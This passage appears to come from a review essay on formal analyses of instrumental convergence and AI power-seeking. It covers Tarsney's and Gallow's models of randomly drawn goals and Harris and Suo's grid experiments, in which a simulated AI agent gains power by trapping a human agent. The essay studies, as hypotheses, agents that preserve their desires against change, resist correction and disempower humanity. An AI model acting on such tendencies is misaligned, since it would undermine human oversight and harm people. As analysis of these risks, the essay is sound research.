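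The stated conditions are at least easier to check than a claim about most goals. To argue that an indifferent agent would leave Earth alone, someone would have to show that Earth's resources aren't worth the effort of taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model. They expect convergence in a wide class of such models but note that a theorem about one of them doesn't prove the general thesis.

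### Which probability matters for risk

Tarsney leaves exact probabilities to future research and says they are in a sense beside the point for catastrophic risk. An even chance that the first superintelligent agent shows power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about".

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He observes that most people pursue some money, but very few seek total control over humanity.

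This claim sets requirements for both how likely the pursuit is and how far it goes. The likelihood requirement seems too strict. Thorstad takes his version of the risk argument from Joe Carlsmith, whose premise is that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If each of 100 systems had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be an over 99% chance of at least one doing it. Systems with similar training wouldn't be independent, but even a single 5% chance would matter if the result were a permanent catastrophe.

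The second requirement is reasonable, and none of Tarsney's grades meets it. The boost machine has the absolute grade over the plain one, but choosing it harms nobody. Tarsney points out that power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the formal analysis to others.

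The weak grade also can't establish the even chance he mentions, because two identical machines satisfy it when a random agent chooses each with probability 1/2. His figure also concerns an actual AI system, and he doesn't claim that the goals of such systems will be close to random. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and failure would leave it worse off. That depends on the distribution of goals, as it does for the gamble on absolute power.

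## How large the tendency is once a distribution of goals is fixed

Tarsney's grades have to hold for many distributions at once, so they rarely give a percentage. Gallow specifies how to draw an agent's goals at random, so one can calculate how strong a tendency is and compare it with a threshold.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. A desire function is a utility function over finitely many "worlds", or possible outcomes, and it gives higher numbers to worlds that satisfy the agent better. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if they come from a continuous distribution that meets three conditions.

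- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Values are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to be a given amount better than average as the same amount worse.
- Values are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about the others.

Tarsney's symmetry concerns swapping outcomes. Neither Tarsney's conditions nor Gallow's imply the other's, because Gallow allows agents to feel more strongly about some worlds than others, as long as the average stays the same, while Tarsney allows the values of different outcomes to depend on each other. For some results, Gallow also assumes that all values come from the same normal distribution, which satisfies both sets of conditions.

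Gallow focuses on "grand world" decisions, in which the description of a world includes what the agent did, so two different acts never lead to the same world. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to dismantle humanity, and Gallow wants to allow for that possibility.

Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that wants paperclips would give nearly the same value to two worlds that differ only in the position of one atom, but under independence their values are unrelated. Desires that satisfy independence resemble the hash function that Arbital's definition excludes.

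### The equal-chance baseline

Suppose we reflect every world's value around the mean μ, so that a world 3 points above it becomes one 3 points below. The reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones, and they reverse the agent's preference between any two acts. The agent therefore prefers A to B with probability 1/2 for any acts A and B, including staying on and shutting down in a one-off choice.

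When there are more than two acts, no act can be best with probability above 50%, because the best act has to beat every rival and an act beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with n acts, each is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

Gallow compares the probability of each act with 1/n, the probability it would have if all n acts were equally likely. If convergence required a probability above one half instead, no act in a one-off decision could qualify. He calls an act above the 1/n baseline convergent in a weak sense, since the agent is more likely to choose it than some alternatives but may still be unlikely to choose it. He compares this to picking a number between one and a billion, where people favour round numbers but are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

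### A bias against chance

In Gallow's numerical example, an agent chooses between three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He shows the spread of each act's expected utility but doesn't describe the acts. These three acts would produce his figures if desires are normal:

- one world for certain,
- a coin toss between two other worlds,
- an even draw from four more worlds.

An average of several independent values varies less than a single value. If one world's value has a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the coin toss between two worlds has a standard deviation of 0.71, and that of the draw from four has 0.5. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be far above or far below average, so it is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Gallow proves that with normally distributed desires, an act's probability of being best always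 rises as it leaves less to chance, if the other acts stay the same.

Changing the distribution can reverse this bias. Suppose each world is equally likely to have a positive or a negative value, and the size of that value is 10 to the power of a random number between 0 and 1,000. These desires still meet Gallow's conditions for random sampling, but the value of one of the seven worlds is now almost always larger in size than the other six values combined.

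An act with k possible worlds includes this dominant world with probability k/7. It is then best half the time, when the dominant world's value is positive. If another act includes the dominant world, that act is worst half the time, and the remaining two are equally likely to be best. The probability that an act with k worlds is best is therefore about

1/2 × k/7 + 1/4 × (1 − k/7) = 1/4 + k/28.

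The table compares these two distributions with a third, in which the agent values one randomly chosen world at 1 and the rest at 0. The third distribution is symmetric in Tarsney's sense but violates Gallow's independence condition, because if one world has value 1, every other world must have value 0.

| Desires | Certain world | Coin toss between two | Draw from four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
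| Normal | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Spread over 1,000 orders of magnitude | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| One favourite world | 14% | 29% | 57% |

The certain world is above the 33.3% baseline in the first row, and the draw from four is above it in the other two. Only the 57% in the last row passes a threshold of one half, and no value is close to 90%. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options predicts choices under every distribution he allows, so we should expect some reversals of this kind.

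Gallow sees no reason why this bias would favour the strategies on Bostrom's list, even when desires are normal. An agent that improves its own thinking may not know what it will choose afterwards. If an agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow does find a bias towards preserving desires, which is on Bostrom's list. In Gallow's example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. This has the same structure as the street example, with keeping desires in place of going to the café.

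Gallow says only that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values of the three possible worlds all come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, as in the café example.

The share for keeping desires changes if agents feel more strongly about some of these worlds than others. If they feel very strongly, for or against, about the world with changed desires and weakly about the other two, changing is best nearly half the time, so the share falls towards 50%. If they feel strongly only about the other two worlds, changing is best only when both are worse than average, so the share rises towards 75%. Gallow's conditions don't allow a share outside this range, so the direction of the bias is more robust here than in the example with three acts.

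The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either wait or take the prize and end the game. Taking the first prize is best only if it is the agent's favourite. If all the prizes' values come from the same distribution, waiting on the first day is best for 80% of agents when there are five prizes and 90% when there are ten. But if agents have much stronger feelings about the first prize than about the others, the share falls towards 50%, however many prizes there are.

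| Choice, with values from one normal distribution | Share | Baseline | Above baseline? | Above one half? | At least 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain world, out of three acts | 38% | 33% | yes | no | no |
| Keep desires | 67% | 50% | yes | yes | no |
| Wait, five prizes | 80% | 50% | yes | yes | no |
| Wait, ten prizes | 90% | 50% | yes | yes | yes |

All four are convergent by Gallow's standard. Three are convergent on Tarsney's reading of "most" as "more likely than not", and only the last reaches Arbital's threshold.

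The baseline also depends on what counts as an option. On the first day there are two acts, take and wait, so the baseline for waiting is 1/2. But there are five plans, one for each of the five prizes, and four of them start with waiting. If each plan is equally likely, the baseline is 80%, which is exactly how often the agent waits, so someone who counts plans instead of acts would find no bias.

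### Why Gallow doesn't call this a pursuit of power

A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow says an agent with normal desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at the start.

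He gives no figure, but his assumptions allow an estimate. If the game allows only one round, the agent plays with probability 50%. With up to two rounds, the probability is 64%, and with no limit it is about 76%. The probability stops rising because plans with many rounds leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be best. So playing is convergent at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%, and self-preservation is not convergent at either threshold.

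Gallow adds that an agent that reasons backwards from its later choices would take the safe option more often than one that commits to a plan at the start. But both should play the roulette game equally often, because nobody predicts the agent's choice and, as long as its desires don't change, the best plan at the start is still the best after it survives a round. The two kinds of agent do differ in his example about predictions, where one that reasons backwards gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction of its next choice. It expects to end up with 9 paperclips, while one that can commit expects 99.

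The roulette example is less of a problem for Tarsney's definitions of power. The safe option leads to one world for certain, while every plan that involves playing could lead to more than one. Playing therefore doesn't offer a relabelled copy of the safe option, and Tarsney's definitions don't rank playing as giving more power.

Gallow gives other reasons not to equate more choices with power, or with a threat to humanity. More options take longer to consider, and having more of them than others do can cause resentment. Other people also force decisions on an agent, so a future without humans might involve fewer choices. An agent that wants to preserve its desires might resist people who try to change them, but those people might also help it get what it wants. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

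### Power on small grids

Most of the numerical work concerns power in Turner and colleagues' sense (the average value an agent can attain) rather than the share of goals that favour an act. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo report the last of a series of experiments on grids where an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. They used a 3 × 3 grid, a maze with 31 cells and a larger irregular grid, with discount rates γ from 0.01 to 0.99. They always drew rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

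With a single agent and a low γ, power was highest at junctions and lowest at dead ends. With a high γ, it was concentrated in the cells closest to the centre of the whole grid.

The first result follows from the definition of power. When γ is close to 0, power is the expected value of the highest reward among the n cells the agent could occupy next, which is n/(n+1) for uniform rewards. Power is therefore 0.67 at a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, 0.75 in a corridor, and 0.80 at a three-way junction.

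Harris and Suo note that real rewards are often sparser than this, and they leave other distributions to future work. In the short-sighted case, if each cell has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0, power is about 0.020 at a dead end and 0.039 at a junction. The junction's advantage grows from 20% to almost 100%. The junction has more power under any distribution that draws each cell's reward independently and in the same way, unless the reward is always the same. But a simplicity prior gives more weight to rewards for cells with short names, so a dead end beside such a cell could have more power than a junction.

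Power on a grid doesn't show where an agent will end up. When γ is close to 1, an agent on the 3 × 3 grid goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. Harris and Suo found that the centre had the most power, but it is the highest-reward cell for 1/9 of reward functions, the same share as each corner.

They also put two agents, representing a human and an AI, in the same grid. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of its reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. The AI agent then learns its own best policies against the human agent's fixed ones. The agents' rewards are unrelated, but in the maze, positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' power, where −1 would mean perfectly opposed.

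| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could not occupy the same cell, short-sighted agents were less opposed, because both lost power when they stood next to each other. Far-sighted agents were more opposed, because the AI gained power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

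The negative correlations for agents that can share a cell depend on how the experiment describes outcomes. A state records both agents' positions, and each agent draws a separate reward for every pair of positions. The human's reward for being in a given cell therefore changes at random whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other's power, and the correlation over all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. Agents that can't share a cell could still block each other, so this argument doesn't apply to the last column.

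Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal. They have since released their code so that others can extend the experiments. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no similar calculations of power or of the share of goals favouring an act. The closest was *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which uses a small grid to calculate two reference values for judging an agent's performance. Neither value is a share of goals.

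The search also found no numerical experiment that varied the programming language or the maximum program length, but a small one looks feasible. A computer could run each of the roughly one million strings of exactly 20 bits, Arbital's minimum length, as a program that assigns rewards to the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid, stopping any that take too long. Finding the best policy for each program would give the share of programs that show the tendency in that language. Repeating this with another language or a longer limit would show how much the share changes.
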